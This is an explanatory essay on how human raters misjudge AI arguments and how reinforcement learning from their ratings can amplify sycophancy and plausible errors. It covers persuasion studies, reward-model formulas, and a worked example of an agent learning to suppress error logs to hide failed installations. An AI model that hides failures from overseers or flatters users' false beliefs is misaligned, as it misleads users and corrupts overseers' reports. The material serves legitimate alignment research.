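The theory predicts that people will be less critical of their own arguments than of other people's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants solved reasoning problems, gave an argument for each answer, and then evaluated other people's arguments about the same problems. On one problem, the experimenters presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's. Among those who did not notice the switch, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if the answer was invalid, so they were not just being contrary.

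This result is only partly reassuring about raters, whose job is to evaluate other people's arguments. Trouche and colleagues' participants thought they had answered differently, so they were looking for flaws in a conclusion they believed they had rejected. The experiment does not show that people are equally demanding when a stranger's argument reaches the conclusion they expected, and research on belief bias suggests that they may not be.

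The most impressive evidence for the theory comes from studies of groups. In Wason's selection task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards might show E, K, 4 and 7. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most choose the E alone, or the E and the 4. The answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil found that 9% of students working alone solved a version of this task, compared with 75% of small groups.

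Discussion helps here because once someone points out what a vowel behind the 7 would mean, the others can check the point for themselves. The bat-and-ball problem works the same way, since anybody can add 5 cents to $1.05. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) set out the general conditions for demonstrating an answer to a group in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*. The members must share a system of ideas for settling the question and have enough information to settle it. Those who don't have the answer must be able to recognise it when they see it, and those who do must have the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it. When these conditions aren't met, a member who is right has no sure way to convince the rest, and the group is more likely to go with its majority.

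This seriously limits how far the group results apply to training. The argument from approval is most worrying for questions that the rater cannot check, and the conditions for demonstrability fail for those same questions. A rater also usually reads a text alone, without anyone who has reached a different answer and wants to defend it. Debate between models is partly an attempt to supply that opposing argument.

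The evolutionary part of the theory is contested. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that people then came to use it for reflective thinking and for decisions with serious consequences. This dispute matters little for raters, because the groups solved the card problem regardless of why reasoning evolved.

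### Refusing to be persuaded

People who cannot check an argument can also ignore it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013. (Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to mean giving up after repeated failures.) He describes being convinced by a writer with eccentric theories of ancient history, then equally convinced by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worthless in this subject, and that he should stick with what mainstream historians say.

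The reasoning is a simple application of Bayes' rule:

odds after the argument = odds before × P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false)

The lenient judge from earlier accepts 80% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones, a ratio of 1.6. If sound arguments always have true conclusions and unsound ones always have false conclusions, finding an argument convincing should raise her confidence in its conclusion from 50% to about 62%. If persuaders then get better at writing unsound arguments, until she accepts 80% of those too, the ratio falls to 1, and finding an argument convincing should no longer change her confidence.

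This strategy protects people from clever cranks, but it also makes them reject sound arguments for surprising conclusions. Alexander accepts that drawback for most people most of the time, though he is glad that a few people act on unusual arguments, because otherwise nobody would find out which of those arguments were right.

Ignoring arguments is more harmful when a rater does it, because she then has to judge answers by what she already believed or by who is giving them. Judging by her prior beliefs would reward a model for repeating popular opinion, including its mistakes. If she judged by the source, she would approve nearly everything from a model with a good reputation. She might be right most of the time, but her verdicts wouldn't help identify which of the model's answers are wrong.

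### Advice from a machine

The work described so far is about people persuading people, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which the persuader was usually a language model. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, all with established correct answers, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it and was allowed to lie.

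In the first four conversations, which established the adviser's track record, a helpful adviser always argued for the correct answer and an unhelpful adviser never did. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

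| Last question | Feedback? | Helpful adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

The top two rows come from separate experiments on 123 and 128 students. In both, the adviser was right about half the time on the last question. The bottom two rows come from one larger experiment, which assigned feedback at random and always had the adviser argue for a false answer on the last question.

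With feedback, people learned to discount an adviser that kept being wrong, though it still persuaded them more than half the time on questions they were unsure of. Without feedback, they did not learn this at all. In the bottom row, participants treated the two advisers alike, since the gap in favour of the unhelpful one, 48% against 38%, is well within what chance could produce.

Participants seemed to notice some difference between the advisers. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, they estimated that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one, but they followed both equally. Raters often get no feedback either. Developers commonly ask for their opinions because there is no answer key, and without one nobody can tell raters afterwards which of their verdicts were mistaken.

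### Whether truth is easier to argue for

If soundness makes arguments more persuasive, an adviser should persuade more people when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. Jones and colleagues found mixed evidence of this. On the last question in each of the first two experiments, true answers had no advantage. In the first experiment, the adviser persuaded 76% of participants when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

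The earliest conversations look more encouraging. Across all four experiments, in participants' very first conversation with a language model they disagreed with, the model succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for the truth and 60% when arguing for a falsehood. On the last question the figures were 81% and 78%. (These averages leave out the third experiment's last question, on which the adviser never argued for the truth.)

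Participants' confidence seems to explain much of the contrast. The early conversations were about questions people had answered confidently, while the last question in two of the experiments was one they were unsure of. Jones and colleagues estimate that truth gave the model an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their answer, and about 17 points with people who were 90% confident. Most of the increase came from people who were initially right, because they were much harder to mislead when they were more confident. People who were confidently wrong remained fairly easy to correct.

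Something in the exchange of arguments favoured the truth, at least for people with firm opinions, so this result does not show only that people hold on to what they know. In conversation, true answers won 81% of the time and false ones 48%. In another version of the third experiment, the adviser stated an answer without an argument. Among participants without feedback, these hints in the first four rounds did no better when they were true (25%) than when they were false (32%). However, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, on questions the researchers had picked for being tricky.

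Some of the advantage may also have come from the model rather than from the people judging it. The true answer was nearly always the one the model would have given anyway, and it may argue better for such answers. The model also conceded in 8% of conversations when its assigned answer was false, but in only one of 1,467 when its answer was true. Excluding these concessions took the overall advantage of truth just below the usual threshold of statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained. These experiments cannot show that truth has any advantage when a model would give the wrong answer unprompted or has learned to defend it well, and those cases matter most for training.

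The fourth experiment compared a model with human persuaders, who had the same instructions. On the last question, people succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33% when they argued for a false one. The model succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. This might mean that truth matters less as persuaders get better, but the difference between the two gaps (32 points for people and 15 for the model) was not statistically significant.

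In the first and last conversations where a model's track record could not distort the comparison, the model persuaded 81% of people when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. If we treat these as acceptance rates for sound and unsound arguments, d′ is about 0.3, compared with 0.84 for the two imaginary judges described earlier. The comparison is rough because the people who heard true answers had started out wrong and those who heard false answers had started out right. Still, it suggests that participants were much better than chance at resisting falsehoods only in favourable conditions.

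Most of these participants were psychology students, and nobody paid them to be accurate. In the first experiment, their conversations averaged just over a minute. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were a little harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as experts in a subject were not. Paid workers with plenty of time might do better, since they have a reason to think hard and can look things up.

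### What twenty minutes of research can do

For *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They estimated again after reading an answer written by a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a third time after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without help from AI.

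The model answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly, and participants knew that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received questions, written by the same model, meant to help them check its answer.

Participants were right about as often with the list (73%) as without it (74%). The list may not have helped because it was not very good. Experts who reviewed the lists for questions the model had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

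A participant who did no research and accepted everything the model wrote would have scored 75%, despite a false positive rate of 100%. The participants scored slightly less than that, so they must have lost slightly more accuracy by rejecting the model's correct answers than they gained by catching its mistakes.

Their estimates contain some information that the accuracy figures don't show. After research, participants had moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, so they were not deferring blindly. But their confidence in a wrong answer also rose when they read it, and rose again after they tried to check it. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, and some said that AI is usually right.

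Finding nothing to contradict an answer can be a good reason to trust it. Suppose a participant thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and her search would expose half of all wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing, she should raise her estimate to about 86%. But across many wrong answers, she would find the mistake half the time and lower her estimate to zero, so her average confidence in them would fall from 75% to 43%. With a less effective search it would fall by less, but as long as she knows how effective her search is, it should never rise.

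Average confidence in wrong answers rose, so participants probably read too much into the absence of contradictions, which Recchia and colleagues call confirmation bias. Participants may instead have been slow to take the model's reputation into account and still adjusting for it when they gave their final estimates. Both explanations suggest that the research was a poor check on the model's answers, but the experiment cannot separate them because no group saw the model's answer and then gave a final estimate without doing research.

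The participants were non-experts working on specialist questions, and experts would presumably catch more errors. But the model was from 2023. People who defer to a better model are right more often, and its remaining errors are probably harder to find, so the gap between how often people are right and how well they can spot a mistake is likely to widen.

### A success that may have been deference

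That gap also complicates an earlier, more hopeful result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in scalable oversight, the attempt to let people judge work that they could not reliably judge unaided. Participants who chatted with a language model before answering difficult questions did better than either the model alone or people without its help. The paper attributes this partly to strategies such as cross-examining the model.

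Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. Participants did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may often have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

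That strategy can score higher than either partner alone without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 55%. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest, she can expect to score 76%. But once the model can also answer every question she can, she can't improve on its score, because she hasn't learned to tell when it is wrong.

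The transcripts do not prove that this happened, because people probably ask more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. Bowman and colleagues also used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that participants had too little time to read. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the length of a conversation and success, and they point out that the strategy would have been of little use because people couldn't know the answers beforehand. The reanalysis therefore offers an alternative explanation for the results on the exam questions but does not undermine the gain on the stories.

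### What persuasion experiments measure

A larger body of research measures how much AI can change people's minds, usually on questions with no established correct answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most demanding tests so far, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again.

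The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. They moved people by an average of 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

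The AI systems' advantage in changing attitudes appears to come from volume. They wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The restriction also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

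None of this shows, by itself, that people accept unsound arguments. There is no ground truth for whether a person should rate a housing policy at 40 or at 54, and someone who has just heard 37 relevant facts may have good reason to change her mind. The size of the shift measures how readily people accept arguments, but not how well they tell sound ones from unsound ones, since an excellent persuader could produce the same shift with either.

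We can learn about soundness only by looking at whether accuracy made a difference. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the persuaders' claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

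The last comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on very few conditions and the researchers did not vary accuracy at random. It fits Petty and Cacioppo's finding that the number of arguments sways people with little stake in the issue. The low correlation with suspicion is harder to dismiss. These listeners were largely unable to tell when their partner was giving them false premises. The study did not test whether they would have noticed conclusions that did not follow from the premises.

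Most of the persuasion also wore off. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This makes the effect on public opinion less worrying, but it does not help with training, because raters judge an argument within minutes of reading it.

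## How raters' errors enter the reward and grow in training

One rater's mistake has little effect on a model, because her verdict is one among thousands and most of the others may well be right. Whether mistakes like hers change the model's behaviour depends on how the reward model turns comparisons into scores and how strongly training favours high scores. Both steps can be idealised as short formulas that show when errors shrink and when they grow.

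### From comparisons to scores

Raters usually compare two answers, but training needs a score for each one. Developers commonly get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

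P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by 1 it is 73%, and if A leads by 2 it is 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Turning the formula round gives the score difference that a set of choices implies:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

If raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, A's score is higher than B's by ln 9, or about 2.2. If they prefer A 60% of the time, the gap is about 0.41. So the gap between two scores measures how consistently raters prefer one answer, which isn't the same as how much better that answer is.

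A reward model is trained to predict raters' choices. If raters prefer a plausible error to the correct answer 60% of the time, the model will give the error the higher score even if it fits those choices perfectly.

### Random and systematic error

Neural networks tolerate a surprising number of bad labels, which is a fairly good reason to expect raters' mistakes to reduce a model's accuracy a little and do no worse damage. An image classifier can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided that the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one.

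That result depends mostly on the proviso. Random labels are spread over all the wrong digits, so the right digit is still the most common label. Random errors in comparisons have a similar effect. If half of all verdicts were coin tosses, a 90% preference would appear in the data as 70%, and a 60% preference as 55%. The score differences shrink but keep their signs, so a reward model with enough data still ranks the answers in the same order. Developers can make up for much of the shrinkage by training harder.

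*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a direct test of this. The researchers replaced varying shares of the labels in a preference dataset with random ones and trained reward models on the result. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random and 75.7% with half random. It fell to 53.2%, close to guessing, only when every label was random. The losses were larger on reasoning and difficult conversations, so even random noise does more harm where the judgement is hard.

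Systematic errors do not cancel in this way, as the bat-and-ball example showed. If the people labelling digits regularly mistook one style of 1 for a 7, the classifier would learn to label those 1s as 7s. Likewise, if raters prefer a plausible error to the correct answer 60% of the time, more comparisons only make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking.

Real preference data contain both kinds of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of noisy labels in several public datasets ranges from 1.4% to 48%. It also notes that the noise depends on the prompt, since raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous ones. A shared bias needs to be only slightly stronger than the raters' grasp of the question to determine which answer scores higher. On prompts where raters can barely tell which answer is right, any tendency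 they share, such as a liking for the longer answer, will probably decide the result.

A shared tendency could also come from raters' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distress may change what raters reward, and that the reward model then learns an average of their preferences across these states. For example, rested raters might prefer the correct answer to a plausible error 60% of the time, and exhausted raters only 30%. If two thirds of the verdicts came from exhausted raters, the correct answer would be preferred only 40% of the time overall, and the error would get the higher score even though rested raters alone would have scored it lower.

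Such a lean survives averaging even if raters make their errors independently. Correlation between raters is a separate problem, because it means that each extra verdict adds less information. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two verdicts, 1,000 of them are worth about as much as 20 independent ones. (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer the effect of stress as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they have not measured it. Most of the public evidence of strain concerns people who label harmful content, and there is less about people who rank answers.)

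### From scores to behaviour

Training raises the model's average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The usual penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. With that penalty the problem has an exact solution:

P_trained(y) = P_base(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

Here P_base(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's score, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β is the optimisation pressure, which is large when the penalty is weak. Under this formula, training reweights the answers that the model could already give. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^β.

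In an invented example, a model's answers to a set of questions start out 60% correct, 30% plainly wrong and 10% plausibly wrong. Raters prefer correct answers to plainly wrong ones 90% of the time, but prefer plausibly wrong answers to correct ones 60% of the time. If correct answers score 0, plainly wrong ones score −2.2 and plausibly wrong ones score 0.41.

| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 |
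|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 77% | 44% |
| Plainly wrong | 30% | 4% | almost 0% |
| Plausibly wrong | 10% | 19% | 56% |
| All errors | 40% | 23% | 56% |

At β = 1 the training looks like a success, since the error rate has fallen from 40% to about 23%. Training has removed nearly all of the errors that raters catch, but the plausible errors that they miss have almost doubled. Beyond that point there are few catchable errors left to remove, so the growth in plausible errors raises the total. The error rate passes its original 40% at a β of about 3.4 and reaches about 56% at β = 5, when practically all errors are the kind raters miss.

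The average score rises from −0.62 before training to −0.02 at β = 1 and 0.23 at β = 5. Under the formula, more pressure can never lower the average score, so it would not reveal a loss of truthfulness.

The result depends heavily on whether raters prefer the correct answer to the plausible error more or less than half the time. If they prefer it 55% of the time instead of 40%, with everything else unchanged, errors fall to about 6% at β = 5. Given a lot of data and pressure, raters who are barely better than chance at spotting plausible errors would be good enough, but training would go badly wrong if they were slightly worse than chance. Irving and Askell suspected that debate has a similar threshold for its judges, and this much simpler setting has one for each kind of error.

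Developers could avoid the later part of the table by stopping training early, and in practice they do limit it, but it is hard to know when to stop. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise text and varied the strength of the penalty. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, although the predicted score kept rising. People could see the decline because the error was in the reward model's predictions of their judgments. When the raters themselves are mistaken, they rate the answers higher as the answers get worse, so developers need an independent source of ground truth to find the turning point.

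The penalty does protect against stranger ways of winning approval, such as bribing or threatening raters, which a model might in principle learn. Suppose the original model would offer a bribe once in a billion answers. At β = 1, the bribe would become as common as an ordinary answer only if raters preferred it by odds of a billion to one. A plausible mistake that the model already makes 10% of the time could become common with a much weaker preference. Moderate training should therefore mostly amplify familiar errors, and a model that has learned from human writing has many of these. But the protection weakens quickly as β rises. At β = 5, a 98% preference for the bribe would be enough to make it as common as an ordinary answer.

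### When a fault becomes more common

Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia work out the general rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Let g be 1 for an answer with some fault and 0 for an answer without it. Training then changes the frequency of the fault by

Cov(g, e^(β r)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the original model's answers. In words, the fault becomes more common exactly when faulty answers have a higher average value of e^(β r) than the others. If β is small, this amounts to comparing the average scores of the two groups. If β is large, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, and a few very appealing faulty answers can outweigh many poor ones.

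In the invented example, wrong answers score about 1.5 points less than correct ones on average, so weak training reduces errors. But the highest-scoring answers are plausible errors, so strong training makes those errors more common. The size of the change also depends on how often the fault occurred before training. If the original model almost always gives the correct answer whatever the user believes, there are hardly any faulty answers for training to reinforce.

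The fault that Shapira and colleagues have in mind is sycophancy. To find out whether raters' preferences lead the reward to favour it, they look only at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their bias statistic is

B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If B is positive, agreeing answers have the higher average score, and a small amount of training makes the model more sycophantic.

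The sign of B does not always match what raters usually prefer. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreeing would be outrageous. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet B is about −0.09, and the average score favours correction. Counting how often raters side with the user can therefore give the wrong idea of what training will do.

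Raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistake because they find it kinder, even when they know it is wrong. They might also share the mistake and favour the answer they believe, much as people do in experiments on belief bias. If shared mistakes explain much of this preference, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is, but they have not tested this.

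A similar rule applies when developers skip the extra training and use best-of-N selection, which means generating N answers and returning the one with the highest score. The change in the fault's frequency is then

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Here only an answer's rank matters. In the invented example a plausible error beats everything else, so one among the N candidates is enough to win. Errors fall from 40% to 28% with two candidates, return to 41% with five and reach 65% with ten. The figures would be the same if raters preferred plausible errors only 51% of the time.

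### How often public reward models favour a falsehood

To test whether real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues added a user's opinion to questions from factual benchmarks. One prompt asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, which it can't, and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and three public reward models trained on human comparisons scored them all.

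Answers that sided with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, which counts against the idea that reward models generally favour agreement. But a third of prompts is still a large share if each one pushes a model towards confirming a mistake.

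These figures could be too high. The language model had instructions to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, so the sets probably differ in tone as well as content. The reward models may have given some answers higher scores for their encouraging tone, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. At least one question, about the model's favourite colour, has no false answer to agree with. The reward models also had only 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and developers of commercial systems often use much larger ones.

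The researchers then tested whether the score gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher, and applied best-of-N selection to the answers of a different model. On prompts where agreement had scored higher, a larger N produced more sycophantic answers, and on the rest it produced fewer. Some such pattern was almost bound to appear, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. Still, the test shows that a gap measured on answers written to order carries over to answers that another model gives without those instructions. (A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic too, which bears on the separate question of what training on approval has done to real systems.)

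### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that would stop training from adding to sycophancy while changing the result of training as little as possible. It subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β r) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing answers all score 0.5 points more than correcting ones. Training at β = 2 would raise the rate to about 40%. The formula gives a penalty of 0.5, which cancels the advantage and returns the rate to 20%. They prove that the corrected model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all trained models that are no more sycophantic than the original. The correction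 does not make the model less sycophantic than the original.

The weakness of the penalty is that it depends on detecting agreement reliably. People often only hint at their opinions, and an answer can endorse a view through which points it includes, so a detector will make mistakes. Training against the penalty then rewards answers that agree in ways the detector misses, just as training on ratings rewards answers that benefit from raters' errors.

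The penalty also applies only where the user's belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. That is easy on a benchmark with an answer key, but on questions that neither raters nor developers can settle, nobody can tell when to apply the penalty. Penalising agreement everywhere would teach the model to contradict people who are right. The penalty seems best suited to popular misconceptions that experts have already refuted. The paper proves the penalty's properties but doesn't test it, although it cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

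All of these results assume an idealized version of RLHF, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum. The link between B and the average scores also requires raters' choices to fit the Bradley-Terry model, or to depart from it by less than the bias. Actual training meets none of these conditions, which could weaken or strengthen the amplification. The formulas are therefore a better guide to the direction in which a bias pushes a model than to how far the model will move.

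### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters in these examples saw the whole answer and misjudged it. A rater can also reason perfectly and still reward a bad output because she cannot see what the system did, as happened when the robotic hand moved into the raters' line of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training does in such cases.

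In their main example, a software agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that depends on them. The rater sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try with error messages switched off. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r.

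If the log reports that the drivers are in place and does not mention CUDA, either the agent stopped there or it failed and hid the error. Let p be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. A sensible rater will value the silent log at its expected worth:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r)

A failure that she can see is worth 1 − 5 = −4. So she prefers the silent log whenever

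p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r = 5 and a rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, she values the silent log at −1 and a visible failure at −4, although a hidden failure is actually worth −9. A successful installation shows up in the log either way, so switching off error messages can only improve the agent's score, and training on her ratings teaches the agent to do so. To prevent this, she would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

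The agent whose logs she rated may really have hidden a failure behind one silent log in five, in which case her 20% was exactly right and she was not too trusting. Training then changes the agent while the reward stays the same, until every silent log hides a failure. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew precisely how the agent behaves would not be misled on average, but they call that case unrealistic. Coming close to it would presumably mean collecting new ratings as the agent changes, from raters who know how it has changed.

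Lang and colleagues also prove a more general result. For any way of behaving, the average value that the rater perceives differs from the true average value by

perceived − true = overestimation − underestimation

where the terms on the right are the average amounts by which she rates outcomes too high and too low. Now compare the best possible behaviour with the behaviour that training selects, and suppose that they really differ. The selected behaviour has a higher perceived value and a lower true value, so the left-hand side has grown. That can happen only if overestimation has gone up, underestimation has gone down, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in overestimation "deceptive inflation", a term that does not require the agent to intend anything. When the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, they call it "overjustification".

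Another of their examples shows why more suspicion doesn't always help. The agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. This time, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the rater would rather not read. If she assumes silence means success, the agent learns to skip the installation, since it is rewarded anyway, and if she is suspicious, it learns to fill the log with details she doesn't want. She can't get the quiet installation she prefers at any level of trust, because skipping the installation leaves the same log as a quiet success and carries no risk of a visible failure.

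Lang and colleagues confirmed the thresholds in small simulations that used a formula in place of a human rater. Real people do not compute expected values over everything an agent might have done, so the thresholds' exact values have little practical meaning. The general result also assumes that there are unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same log.

That result holds whatever the reason for the rater's misjudgment, because the proof places no restriction on her beliefs about the events behind the log. It therefore covers credulous raters as well as uninformed ones. If every answer is either right or wrong and she either accepts or rejects it, overestimation is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted.

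The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Showing the CUDA rater the full record of the installation would solve the problem. Someone who accepts 10 cents as the price of the ball has already seen the whole argument, so more information will not help her. Many real cases fall between these two. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could in theory have traced every line of code, but with ten minutes per program they mostly had to rely on a few simple tests. Their errors came partly from missing information and probably partly from poor judgement, and the reward would have been the same whichever was the cause.

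## Whether models trained on approval have learned to mislead

The formulas predict that training will amplify an error when raters tend to prefer it to the correct answer. Whether this has happened in real models depends on which answers raters preferred and how training on those preferences changed the models.

### What raters have rewarded

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked online workers to read summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of which came from language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked which of ten specific faults each text had, if any. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it too, but by much less.

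People may not have minded factual errors much, but they also missed many of them. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The workers underestimated how often answers contained factual errors, especially when the answers were assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but by the researchers' count they contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less.

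Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation can't show whether confidence made answers seem better or whether raters heard more confidence in answers they already thought were good. Llama 2, a Meta model trained heavily with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. Training that rewarded confidence would produce this pattern, but the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this part of their evidence preliminary.

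Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied agreement rather than tone. All five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. To see whether human preferences might be responsible, they analysed existing comparisons between replies and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models also preferred a convincing sycophantic reply to a correct one "a non-negligible fraction of the time", which suggests that they usually preferred the correct reply. Optimising outputs to score well with a reward model sometimes made them less truthful. The researchers conclude that human preferences are probably part of the cause of sycophancy.

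Users are often right, so a preference for agreement is not necessarily a mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounts for this by considering whether the user's claim was valid. It examines three collections of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The differences were often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred replies than in rejected ones across four datasets.

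The 2023 result seems to have been right that human preferences tend to favour flattery, but they do not favour it in every case. This is only partly reassuring, because the preference can be small on average but strong on particular kinds of question, and training can respond to each kind separately. Shapira and colleagues found something similar in reward models, which favoured agreement with a false belief on about a third of prompts.

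### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

None of this directly shows that training makes people easier to mislead. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge outputs from a model before and after training, without telling them which were which.

Their first task used QuALITY, the questions about long stories. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people then judged whether the model's answers were right, with three minutes for each answer and the story available to check. They were teachers, writers, editors and college students, all native English speakers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork. The second task was the programming task described earlier, which used problems from a collection called APPS and had ten judges.

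The researchers started with 45 people for the stories and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. The remaining judges were therefore probably more careful than an unscreened group.

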